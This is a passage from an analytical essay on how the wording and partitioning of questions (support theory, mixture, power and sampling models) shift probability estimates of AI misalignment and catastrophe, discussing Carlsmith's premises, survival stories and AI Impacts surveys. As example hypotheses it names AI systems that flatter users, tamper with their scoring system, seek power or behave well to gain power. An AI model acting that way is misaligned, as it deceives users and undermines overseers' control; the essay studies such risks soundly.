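Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found a different exception in 1999. When exactly one of two hypotheses had to be true, people's probabilities for the two sometimes added up to less than 100%. Under both support theory and the account based on random error, they should add up to exactly 100%. In later experiments, Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. They took this as a sign that people do not treat the two hypotheses symmetrically, and extended support theory to allow for it. In Ding and Feldman's replication, by contrast,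 participants' probabilities generally did add up to about 100%.

Benjamin regards results like those of Sloman and Macchi as rare, and thinks the mechanisms behind them may not matter much in general. That is a reasonable reading of the research as a whole, since the great majority of studies find that unpacking raises the total. It is less reassuring for AI, because writers on misalignment often choose odd examples on purpose. The example of an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips shows that a goal can be dangerous without being malicious, but few people would call it a typical goal for a machine.

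Giving a probability for each possibility can also make the total seem lower. Karmarkar and Kupor told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea carried the infection, and another read that seven kinds could carry it. The third group read about the same seven kinds with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Everyone then rated how likely the infection seemed on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

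People who saw the separate probabilities thought the infection was less likely, but just naming the seven fleas did not have this effect. Karmarkar and Kupor think that people combine the small numbers in a way closer to averaging than adding. In further experiments, they found the same effect for both good and bad outcomes, and a single improbable cause was enough to produce it. Adding a cause could even make an outcome seem less likely, although the cause raised its probability.

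These participants already knew the correct total, and they reported an impression instead of estimating a probability. The result therefore applies to readers who see someone else's estimates, and it does not contradict the deaths study, in which people had to produce the numbers themselves.

### Predictions for a list of AI goals

The experiments above were about cars, deaths, illnesses and fleas, so everything that follows about misalignment is inference.

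Naming vivid and plausible goals should raise the total probability. It is easy to imagine an AI that flatters its users because it wants their approval, or one that tampers with the system that scores it. Someone who reads about both will probably find misalignment more likely than someone who reads only that the AI "has unwanted goals". The effect could be large, because Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity is stronger when the evidence is compatible with the hypotheses. A person who considers the goals one at a time could count the same good behaviour in training as evidence for each, without noticing that it doesn't favour any of them over the others.

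Listing strange goals may lower the total probability people give to misalignment. If a question asks about "an AI that wants paperclips, staples, thumbtacks, or anything else its designers would not want", people may judge the whole category by those examples. This prediction is less certain because pneumonia and diabetes are less typical than heart disease but not strange, and absurd examples may have a different effect from ones that are only less typical. What counts as typical also depends on the reader. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk may think of paperclips first, while others may find the example baffling.

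The total probably also depends on whether a survey groups the strange goals in one question or asks about each separately. The disease study put all its examples in one question. If a survey instead asks for separate probabilities for paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, people may give each a few percent, and random error or a tendency to give every option an equal share could raise the total even though no one takes the goals seriously.

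People will probably give too little probability to an item that says only "other misaligned goal". Suppose someone would give 72% to "aligned", 10% to an AI that wants praise, 8% to one that wants control of its reward, 6% to one that wants power, and 4% to other misaligned goals. Her total for misalignment is 28%. If the list leaves out reward and power, she should move their 14 points to the last item, raising it to 18%. If she moves only half of them, as the mechanics did, it gets 11%. The other 7 points go to "aligned" and praise, and if she divides them in proportion to what those items already have, about 6 go to "aligned". Her total for misalignment falls to about 22%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

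AI researchers lack the mechanics' years of experience with real failures, so their shortfall could be larger. But people who work on AI risk often worry about possibilities no one has thought of yet, and some may deliberately reserve a generous share of probability for them. We can't tell from experiments with fault trees which tendency is stronger.

Splitting misalignment into separate routes could also affect an author and her readers in opposite ways. An author who estimates ten routes one by one is likely to reach a higher total than if she had made a single estimate. But if she prints a small probability next to each route, her readers may give misalignment a lower probability than her total.

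## How far a split can move the total

A person's latent credence in misalignment is the probability she would report if the form of the list had no effect on her. Suppose it is 20%. Psychologists and economists have proposed several formulas for predicting the total she actually reports from her latent credence and the list. The formulas largely give the same answers about which lists raise or lower the total, but they differ considerably on how high a long list can push it.

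Nobody can observe a latent credence. Benjamin asks whether it makes sense to speak of a person's "true" beliefs when her answers depend on the list. Economists would normally infer those beliefs from her choices, but the prices traders paid in the market experiments also depended on the list. So the 20% is a quantity inside a model, and estimating it requires assuming a formula.

### The equation of support theory

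In support theory, every description A has a positive number s(A) for its support. If a person divides 100% among the items on a list, the probability she gives to A is

P(A) = s(A) / (the sum of s over all items on the list).

Suppose "aligned" has a support of 8 and "misaligned" has a support of 3. If those are the only two items on the list, misalignment gets a probability of 3/11, or 27%. Replacing "misaligned" with two narrower items that each have a support of 2 raises misalignment's total probability to 4/12, or 33%.

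The total rises because the supports of the parts add up to more than the support of the whole. Support theory assumes that they never add up to less. If A and B can't both be true, s(A or B) is at most s(A) + s(B), where s is support. If these were always equal, support would add up like ordinary probability and splitting would not change the total.

The size of the gap depends on the supports, which the equation does not specify. But the equation implies that splitting one item does not change the ratio between two others. In the example, "aligned" would get four times as much probability as one of the narrower items on any list that contained both.

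### A weighted average with equal shares

To get actual totals, we need a formula that starts from the latent credences. Clemen and Ulu proposed one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). In their model, a person reports a weighted average of her own view and an equal share. If her latent credence in an item is p and the list has n items, she reports

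wp + (1 - w)/n,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight her own view gets. At w = 1 the list has no effect, and at w = 0 she divides the total evenly. The earlier example of someone who always stops halfway between the equal share and her own view had w = 0.5.

Now suppose the list has m misaligned items and k aligned ones. Adding up her answers for the misaligned items gives

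stated P(M) = wP + (1 - w) × m/(m + k),

where P is her latent credence in misalignment as a whole. Subtracting P from both sides shows how far the list has moved her:

stated P(M) - P = (1 - w) × (m/(m + k) - P).

If w is below 1, the stated total is above P, her latent credence in misalignment, exactly when m/(m + k), the share of the list's lines that are misaligned items, is above P. If that share is below P, the stated total is too.

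If P = 0.2 and w = 0.7, then with one misaligned and one aligned item she reports 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%, so even the plain two-item question raises her answer by nine points. With three misaligned items and one aligned item she reports 36.5%, and with nine misaligned and one aligned she reports 41%. With one misaligned item and four aligned items her answer stays at 20%, and with one misaligned and nine aligned it falls to 17%.

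The misaligned items can't make up more than 100% of the list, however long it is, so her total stays below 0.7 × 20% + 30%, or 44%. Adding aligned items can't bring it down to 14% either. The first few splits change the total most. Going from one misaligned item to three adds 7.5 points, going from three to nine adds 4.5, and all further splits together add less than 3.

The ceiling applies only if her answers must add up to 100%. If she is asked a separate yes-or-no question about each goal, every answer moves toward 50%. For nine equally likely unwanted goals, the mixture model then gives a total of 0.7 × 20% + 9 × 15% = 149%.

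Benjamin reports some evidence for this model. When Clemen and Ulu used it to infer people's latent credences from their answers, those credences showed little or no partition dependence. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen and colleagues use a similar average but add two terms for the influence of a person's earlier answers.

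### Raising each credence to a power

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, proposes a different formula. A person's stated probability for an item is proportional to her latent credence raised to a power λ:

stated share of item i = p_i^λ / (the sum of p_j^λ over all items on the list).

This is support theory with support set to s = p^λ. At λ = 1 she reports her latent credences exactly, and at λ = 0 she gives every item an equal share. When λ is between 0 and 1, small credences grow relative to large ones, so splitting a hypothesis raises its total.

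With λ = 0.7 and P = 0.2, the aligned item has a support of 0.8^0.7, or 0.855, and the misaligned item has 0.2^0.7, or 0.324. Misalignment gets 0.324 out of 1.179, about 27%. If we split it into nine equal parts, each has a latent credence of 0.022 and a support of about 0.070. The nine supports add up to 0.627, which raises the total probability of misalignment to 42%.

The table compares the two models, assuming that all the misaligned items are equally likely and so are all the aligned ones.

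| Misaligned items | Aligned items | Mixture model, w = 0.7 | Power model, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 36.5% | 35% |
| 9 | 1 | 41% | 42% |
| 100 | 1 | 43.7% | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 17% | 16% |

The two columns agree about the direction of every change, which is not a coincidence. The odds of misalignment are its probability divided by the probability of alignment, so a 20% credence means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If both sides are split equally, the power model gives

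stated odds = (m/k)^(1 - λ) × (latent odds)^λ.

The stated odds equal the latent odds when m/k equals the latent odds, and exceed them when m/k is larger. For any λ between 0 and 1, this is the same condition as in the mixture model.

If λ is above 1, splitting lowers the total instead. Suleymanov interprets such values as overconfidence, because they make large credences larger and small ones smaller. With λ = 1.5, our person would report 11% for misalignment as a single item and 7% if it were split into three.

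### Why only one of the models has a ceiling

In the power model, the total for misalignment slowly approaches 100% as the number of misaligned items grows. At λ = 0.7, listing ten times as many misaligned items roughly doubles the odds, so it takes a thousand items to reach 75%.

Suleymanov derives the formula by assuming that the person wants to stay close to her latent credences but also prefers not to commit herself. She chooses the answers that minimize a weighted sum of two distances, with weight λ on the distance from her latent credences and 1 - λ on the distance from equal shares. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Her answers are then a geometric average of her latent credences and equal shares. For each item, she multiplies her latent credence to the power λ by the equal share to the power 1 - λ, and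 rescales the results to add up to 100%. The mixture model uses an ordinary average of the same two numbers.

The ordinary and geometric averages give different results for the single aligned item on a list with a hundred misaligned ones. Its latent credence is 80% and its equal share is about 1%. The ordinary average is 56%, because her own view gets 70% of the weight whatever the list looks like. The geometric average is 0.21, because multiplying by a small number makes the product small. The hundred misaligned items add up to 0.32, so after rescaling they have 60% of the total. With a still longer list, the aligned item's equal share and geometric average both shrink toward zero, while the misaligned total stays at about 0.32.

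People are unlikely to answer a survey with a hundred lines, and on the shorter lists in the table the two models differ by at most two percentage points. Asking about each goal in a separate question would be a much better test of the models. For nine equally likely goals, the mixture model then gives a total of 149% and the power model gives 59%. The respondent's latent credence in each goal is about 2%, which the mixture model raises to nearly 17% and the power model to less than 7%.

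The coin-flip experiment described earlier asked eleven such questions, and the adults' answers added up to 345%. Assuming their latent credences were correct, the mixture model reproduces that total with w at about 0.46, but it then gives a 27% chance of no heads, while their average answer was 18%. For the same group, Suleymanov estimates the power model's λ at about 0.23, which gives a total of about 356% and a 17% chance of no heads. So the power model does better on very unlikely outcomes, at least for these adults.

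Another test would split off a goal that hardly anyone thinks an AI would have. Suppose our person's credence that an AI wants staples is one in a million. Given a list with "aligned", "wants staples" and "misaligned in some other way", the person in the mixture model gives staples 10%, and the total for misalignment rises from 29% to 34%. In the power model, the total stays at 27%.

The third test uses the ratios that support theory keeps fixed. Suppose a list gives "aligned" a latent credence of 80%, "wants praise" 10% and "misaligned in some other way" 10%. In the power model, "aligned" gets 4.3 times as much as "wants praise", even after the last item is split into eight. In the mixture model, the split raises the ratio from 3.9 on the three-item list to 5.9 on the ten-item list. An experimenter could check this without knowing people's latent credences, and the lists would be short enough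 for people to take seriously.

### The power model and ten coin flips

Suleymanov tested the power model on the undergraduates' coin-flip answers and found that a λ of about 0.69 fitted best across all four formats. The table gives the model's typical error (the root mean squared error, in percentage points) for each format, assuming that the students' latent credences were the correct probabilities. It also gives the error from supposing that they answered correctly (λ = 1) or divided the total evenly (λ = 0). The last column gives the λ that fits each format best on its own.

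| Format | Error at λ = 0.69 | Error at λ = 1 | Error at λ = 0 | Best λ for this format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven items | 3.20 | 3.24 | 7.46 | 0.82 |
| Five items | 4.50 | 3.77 | 6.15 | 2.17 |
| Three items | 4.06 | 5.87 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Separate questions | 2.65 | 6.15 | 36.27 | 0.70 |

A single λ fits the separate questions very well but makes little difference on the eleven-item list. On the five-item list, it fits worse than assuming the students gave the correct probabilities. On the three-item list, equal shares fit almost perfectly. This is fairly weak support for a fixed λ, since the only large improvement over correct answers comes from questions that involve no list.

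The mixture model has the same problem. When the list went from eleven items to five, the equal share for exactly five heads rose by 10.9 points and the students' average rose by 3.8, which implies that 1 - w is 0.35. When the list went from five items to three, the equal share rose by 13.3 points and the average by only 0.8, which implies that 1 - w is 0.06. The comparison doesn't require any assumption about what the students believed, so mistaken ideas about coins can't explain why the two values differ.

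Suleymanov concludes that λ depends on the list and suggests that people are surer of some comparisons than others. With a separate λ for each format, the error falls to 1.98 points on the five-item list and 0.37 on the three-item list. But if each list has its own λ, the model can't predict the answers to an untested list. Suleymanov accepts that the model may be too flexible and proposes tying λ to how confident a person is about the items on a list, but hasn't yet worked out how.

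If λ can vary between questions, a narrow hypothesis can even get more probability than the broad one that contains it. Suppose our person answers a yes-or-no question about misalignment with λ = 0.7 and reports 27%. Someone then asks her whether an AI will behave well to gain power, a hypothesis to which she gives a latent credence of 5%. If she is much less sure on this question and λ drops to 0.3, she reports 29%.

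People do judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and about 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The power model can fit this result only if we choose suitable values of λ after seeing the answers. An older explanation, that people judge how well a description fits Linda, at least explains why they prefer the feminist version.

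### Errors in recall

The formulas so far describe a pull toward equal shares without saying much about where it comes from. One possible source is the random error in recall that Costello and Watts propose. With an error rate of d and a true proportion of P, a person's average estimate is

P + d - 2dP, which equals (1 - 2d)P + 2d × 1/2.

This is the mixture model for a two-item list, with w = 1 - 2d. An error rate of d = 15% gives w = 0.7 and turns a latent credence of 20% into an estimate of 29%. Random errors and deliberate hedging toward 50% can't be told apart from a person's average answer to a single yes-or-no question.

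The two accounts make different predictions when the list changes. The error formula has no term for the number of items, so it always pulls estimates toward one half. It therefore does not explain why people gave Sunday a lower chance of being the hottest day, and a weekday a higher chance, when the wording brought all seven days to mind. To cover a list whose items must add up to 100%, the formula needs a further assumption, for example that people make a noisy estimate of each item and then rescale the results.

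### Imagining a few cases

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people estimate a probability by imagining possible outcomes, called samples, one at a time and counting how many fit. Someone wondering about misalignment might picture five future AI systems, one of them misaligned.

With so few samples, the raw proportion is unreliable. A person who imagined only one system would have to conclude that misalignment was either certain or impossible. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that she tempers the count with a prior, as if she had already seen a certain number of cases, α, for each item on the list. If she draws N samples, S of which support an item, and the list has n items, her estimate for that item is

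(α + S) / (N + nα).

With no samples, each of the n items gets 1/n. With more samples, the estimate moves toward the person's latent credence. People who know little about a subject presumably draw fewer samples, which would explain why they stay closer to equal shares.

This is again a weighted average, but the weight on her own view is N/(N + nα), which falls as the list gets longer. With five samples and α = 1, it is 71% for two items and 33% for ten. For a latent credence of 20% in misalignment and a single aligned item, the average total is 29% with one misaligned item, 44% with three, 67% with nine and 95% with a hundred. This model has no ceiling either, and its total approaches 100% much faster than the power model's does. This result depends on adding a full α for every new item. If she divided a fixed amount of prior evidence among the items, the weight would stay the same and the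 total would have a ceiling again.

In the business-school experiment, the median probability for Wharton was 60% with two items and 30% with six. With a fixed weight, the mixture model can produce both medians only if w is 0.1 and the latent credence in Wharton is 150%, which is impossible. The power model can produce them with a latent credence of about 86%, if the other five items are equally likely. The sampling model needs only 70%, with N twice as large as α. The medians come from two different groups of students, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that people's own views count for less on a longer list, which makes the 44% ceiling the least secure number in the example.

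The sampling model can also account for a result that the simpler theories had trouble explaining, in which naming untypical diseases made death from disease seem less likely. Zhu and colleagues assume that samples are "autocorrelated", meaning that each tends to resemble the one before it. If a question mentions untypical examples, a person starts by imagining unlikely cases and may not move far from them. The researchers expect their model to reproduce this effect but did not simulate it, because doing so would have required extra assumptions about which examples are close together in people's minds.

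Asking the same person for an estimate several times could help show whether errors come from sampling or from recall. In Costello and Watts's model, the person's answers should vary by the same amount whatever the event. In a sampling model, they should vary most for events near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, and the prior should narrow the range. Zhu and colleagues cite four experiments that confirmed this narrowing. Neither account explains the totals above and below 100% that Idson and colleagues found for pairs of opposite hypotheses.

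### The missing numbers for AI

The values w = 0.7 and λ = 0.7 are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for beliefs about AI. Other values would change the totals more than the choice between the two formulas does on short lists. With the λ of 0.23 that Suleymanov estimated for the adults in the coin-flip study, our person would report 42% for misalignment as a single item and 80% when it was split into nine items.

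Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks with knowledge, so the effect could be strong for a subject as uncertain as AI goals. But someone who has thought about the risk for years may have a settled probability for misalignment as a whole. She might start with that number and divide it among the listed sub-hypotheses. In that case, w would be close to 1 for the total, even if her answers for the individual goals were little better than equal shares.

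The formulas also hold P fixed, so they apply only when the list tells her nothing new.

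## Published estimates of AI risk and the form of the question

Nobody has repeated the business-school experiment with a list of AI goals, but published estimates of AI risk take several forms. Some multiply the probabilities of a series of conditions. Others come from surveys that ask for a single number, or for a division of 100% among several outcomes. Most of these estimates give the probability of catastrophe, which can't be used as the probability of misalignment because a misaligned AI might do little damage, and people could cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what they ask. The estimates can still help us see whether the form of a question affects the answers when the subject is AI.

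### Conditions that must all hold

An AI with any one of twenty unwanted goals is misaligned, so someone who splits misalignment into goals adds up her credences. She can also split an event into conditions that must all hold. A catastrophe might require that someone builds a very powerful AI, that it seeks power, and that nobody manages to stop it. The probability of the catastrophe, C, is then a product:

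P(C) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × P(A3 given A1 and A2) × ...

A coherent person gets the same answer by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions as by answering a single question about C. But suppose she answers a yes-or-no question about each condition, and each answer drifts toward one half as in the mixture model. If six conditions each have a probability of 90% given the earlier ones, the correct product is 53%. With w = 0.7 she reports 78% for each, and the product falls to about 23%. She would say 52% if asked only about C. The power model with λ = 0.7 gives 31% for the product and 52% for the single question.

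The pull toward 50% can also raise the product, because it raises her answer for any condition she thinks less likely than not. With six conditions at 30%, the product rises from 0.07% to 0.22%. A single question would have raised it to 15%. In the mixture model, a chain of yes-or-no questions always gives a lower total than one yes-or-no question about the same event, but either total may be closer to what she really thinks.

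### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

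| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
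| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith calls the credences provisional. He also calls their product a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 even if some of the premises are false. He later put his overall probability above 10%. The change is weak evidence about the effect of the question's format, since he may have changed his mind about AI in the meantime.

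Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the habit of breaking an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities, and ending up with a low number. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of this fallacy because he divided the case for AI doom into five stages. The post points out that even if each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, all five go wrong only 59% of the time. At 80% each, all five go wrong about a third of the time.

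Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the objection must be to the numbers or to the list of stages. People may be reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. This is the pull toward one half, and it could make the total much too low for someone who thinks nearly every stage is likely.

Under the mixture model, a pull toward 50% could have changed Carlsmith's total only slightly. With w = 0.7, nobody would answer a yes-or-no question with more than 85%, but he gives 95% to the last premise, so w must be at least 0.9 if it is the same for all six premises. Removing the pull would then raise four of his credences and lower the two at 40%, and the product would rise from 5.1% to at most 5.6%. Even if w were 0.7 for the first five premises and 95% were exactly what he believed about the last, the product would be only 5.7%. The pull might have affected his answer to a single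 question much more, since with w = 0.7 someone whose latent credence is 5.1% answers 19%.

A person can also make a mistake by forgetting that each probability should be conditional on the earlier conditions being true. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to an AI seeking power on a damaging scale and 50% to humans losing control of it. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that humans would lose control of an AI that had sought power on that scale, the probability of both is 45%, but multiplying her two separate answers gives 25%. She could make this mistake about how the conditions are related even if the form of the list had no effect on her.

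An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of several stages can also leave out other routes to the same event, which is why Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound. Unnamed possibilities are also easy to overlook in the catch-all on a list of goals, but a product of stages has no entry for them, so they get no probability unless the author adds it afterwards.

One commenter on the post about Bentham's Bulldog replied that his number for the second stage was reasonable. Bentham's Bulldog had given about 70% to the claim that training on human feedback will align the large majority of AIs that could decide to seize power. That figure is sensible if the best current methods work, or very probably work, so a critic has to explain why they don't rather than object to multiplying the probabilities of the stages.

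This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, 

but it can't show that someone's other numbers are free of the pull toward one half. Soares, an AI safety researcher, criticizes Carlsmith's report in the way the commenter asks for. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5%, thinks the true figure is much higher, and tries to pinpoint where he and Carlsmith disagree. Another critic took the 80% in the table for the chance that anyone would even try to build an AI that acts as an agent, which would be absurdly low. The premise is about incentives to build and deploy a far more capable kind of system.

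Carlsmith's estimate therefore doesn't show partition dependence. A test for it would have to give one group the six premises and a similar group only the conclusion, then compare their total probabilities.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead lists ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and the period considered is a few thousand years.

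Humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true, so the list splits survival into four alternatives, while destruction requires all four to fail. If each story has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of survival is 50% + 25% + 12.5% + 6.25% = 93.75%, and the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues offer that figure as one example among several. If each story has a 10% chance, the chance of destruction is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. For someone who gives every story between 5% and 25%, they put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five stories at 25% each. Their main conclusion is that a low total requires a lot of confidence somewhere. For example, if the two plateaus have a combined chance of 80%, alignment and oversight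 need a combined chance of more than 75% to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

The pull toward one half would narrow this range from both ends. With w = 0.7, someone who would give each story 90% reports 78%, which raises her total for destruction from 0.01% to 0.23%. For someone who would give each story 10%, the total falls from 66% to 37%.

A person who knew nothing and treated each story as a yes-or-no question would also give every story a 50% chance. If asked directly whether AI will destroy humanity, she would say 50%. If the question instead listed five outcomes, the four stories and destruction, she would give destruction 20%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that for someone who is indifferent, the probability of doom is higher than it first seems because of how the layers of safety are related.

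Adding a fifth story at 50% halves the chance of destruction to about 3%, and ten such stories leave 0.1%. The lower figure is justified if the new story describes a way to survive that the person hadn't counted. If she had already counted it under oversight, she is splitting oversight in two, and the chance that at least one part works must still be the 50% she gave the whole. Two equal parts would get 29% each, because each then fails 71% of the time and both fail 50% of the time. If she gives each part 50% instead, her estimate of the chance of destruction halves only because the list is longer.

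In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung suggests a story that might be missing, in which many superhuman AIs exist, some or all of them misaligned, and each keeps the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as oversight, but Dung calls them atypical examples of oversight at best, because humans might have no control over any of the AIs.

He also worries, more generally, that a list of survival stories will leave some out, so people who use it will overestimate the risk. He doesn't think adding "some other survival story" solves this, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. Defining oversight broadly enough to include the missing cases doesn't help either if people never think of those cases when they pick a number. The mechanics who saw the shortened fault tree made the same error when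 they estimated the probability of "all other problems".

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons she might not, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. There could always be another reason, but it would be surprising. The comparison makes the method seem slightly more reliable than it is, because people have often seen friends miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI.

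In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the case against one item on the list, not the list itself. He argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since nation-states have conflicting goals too, and that an AI may want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. If his arguments persuaded someone to raise their probability of alignment from 50% to 80%, their total probability of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 2.5% with the list unchanged.

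Dung proposes using survival stories for an upper bound on the risk and arguments like Carlsmith's for a lower one. If the lower bound were above the upper, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The 5% and 6.25% above can't be compared this way because Carlsmith's 5% covers power-seeking AI until 2070, while the 6.25% covers thousands of years and includes destruction by people who misuse AI. The bounds also allow only for missing stories. If a person gives probabilities too close to one half, their product can be too high to serve as a lower bound, as with the six conditions at 30%.

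### What AI researchers say when the question changes

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

For one question, respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

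The survey also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions of this question.

| Version of the direct question | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
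| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Dividing the probability equally gives each outcome 20% on the five-outcome question and 50% on a direct question, so partition dependence should make answers to the direct question higher. But the median answers to the five-outcome question and the general direct question are the same.

This is weak evidence against partition dependence, because the two questions aren't about the same event. "Extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment, and the five-outcome question is conditional on machines outperforming humans at everything. Both differences could raise the answers to the five-outcome question and cancel the effect of its longer list. Assumptions about AI progress can change experts' forecasts a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports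 that experts expect cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

Medians are also too coarse to reveal a small effect. In the power model with λ = 0.7, a person who answers 5% to the direct question has a latent credence of about 1.5%. If the other four outcomes are equally likely, she gives "extremely bad" 3.4% on the five-outcome question, which she might well round to 5%. The medians are more informative about the mixture model. With w = 0.7, nobody could answer a yes-or-no question with less than 15%, but at least half of the respondents to the general direct question gave 5% or less, which would require a w of at least 0.9 for them.

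The version about human inability to control AI had a median twice as high as the version about AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances and so can't be more probable. Both are yes-or-no questions, so an equal split would give each answer 50% in both versions and can't explain the difference. The difference does fit support theory, because naming a specific, easily imagined cause could bring more reasons for worry to mind. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may also account for part of the gap. The lower average for the next 100 years is easier to explain, since that question covers less time.

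Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. This range doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the list of alternatives.

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from six leading venues and analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from 5%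 to 10%. A longer list of hypotheses can't explain the rise, because the question didn't include one in either year.

Across all three direct versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. Experts' answers to much the same question therefore differ far more than the typical answers to different questions.

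The largest wording effect in the new survey was on dates. Respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, and that definitions and framing may both contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing effects as a known limitation of expert surveys. The gap is an example of partition dependence only if the two wordings lead people to divide the possibilities differently, which nobody has shown.

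Even a gap between 5% and 50% may have little to do with format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, the survey came more than two years later, and the question added a remark about AI development going "unimpeded". Respondents also picked a range instead of writing a number, which might have moved their answers toward the middle. But who was in the audience could alone account for most of the gap.

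### Percentages and odds

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 test by the institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the probabilities of some other events as examples, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

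The scale and the examples probably explain the difference, but the test changed both at once. Partition dependence doesn't explain it, because both formats ask whether humanity will go extinct or not, so an equal share is 50% in each. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest percentage that comes naturally. Examples of rare events give her something to compare extinction with, but they may also pull her toward tiny numbers, so the lower answer isn't necessarily better.

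The institute's expert panel also answered a question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported the results as probabilities, such as a 28% chance of slow progress. But it had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that each scenario came closest to the truth. Someone who expects progress to land between two scenarios might predict an even split of the panel without thinking that either scenario has a 50% chance. The institute corrected its report, as noted in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Everyone saw the same three scenarios, so the answers can't show whether offering more or fewer scenarios would have changed them.

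The test with percentages and odds suggests that the answer format could change the total probability people give to a long list of unwanted AI goals. If people treat 1% as the smallest answer worth writing down, twenty separate questions about such goals will produce a total of at least 20%. Asking for odds instead could bring the total close to zero.

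## Indifference over goals and its dependence on the list

The formulas for how a list shifts people's answers assume that a person already has a latent credence in misalignment. Someone who knows nothing about AI may not have one. Even if she thinks clearly and ignores the wording of the question, she needs a rule for choosing a probability.

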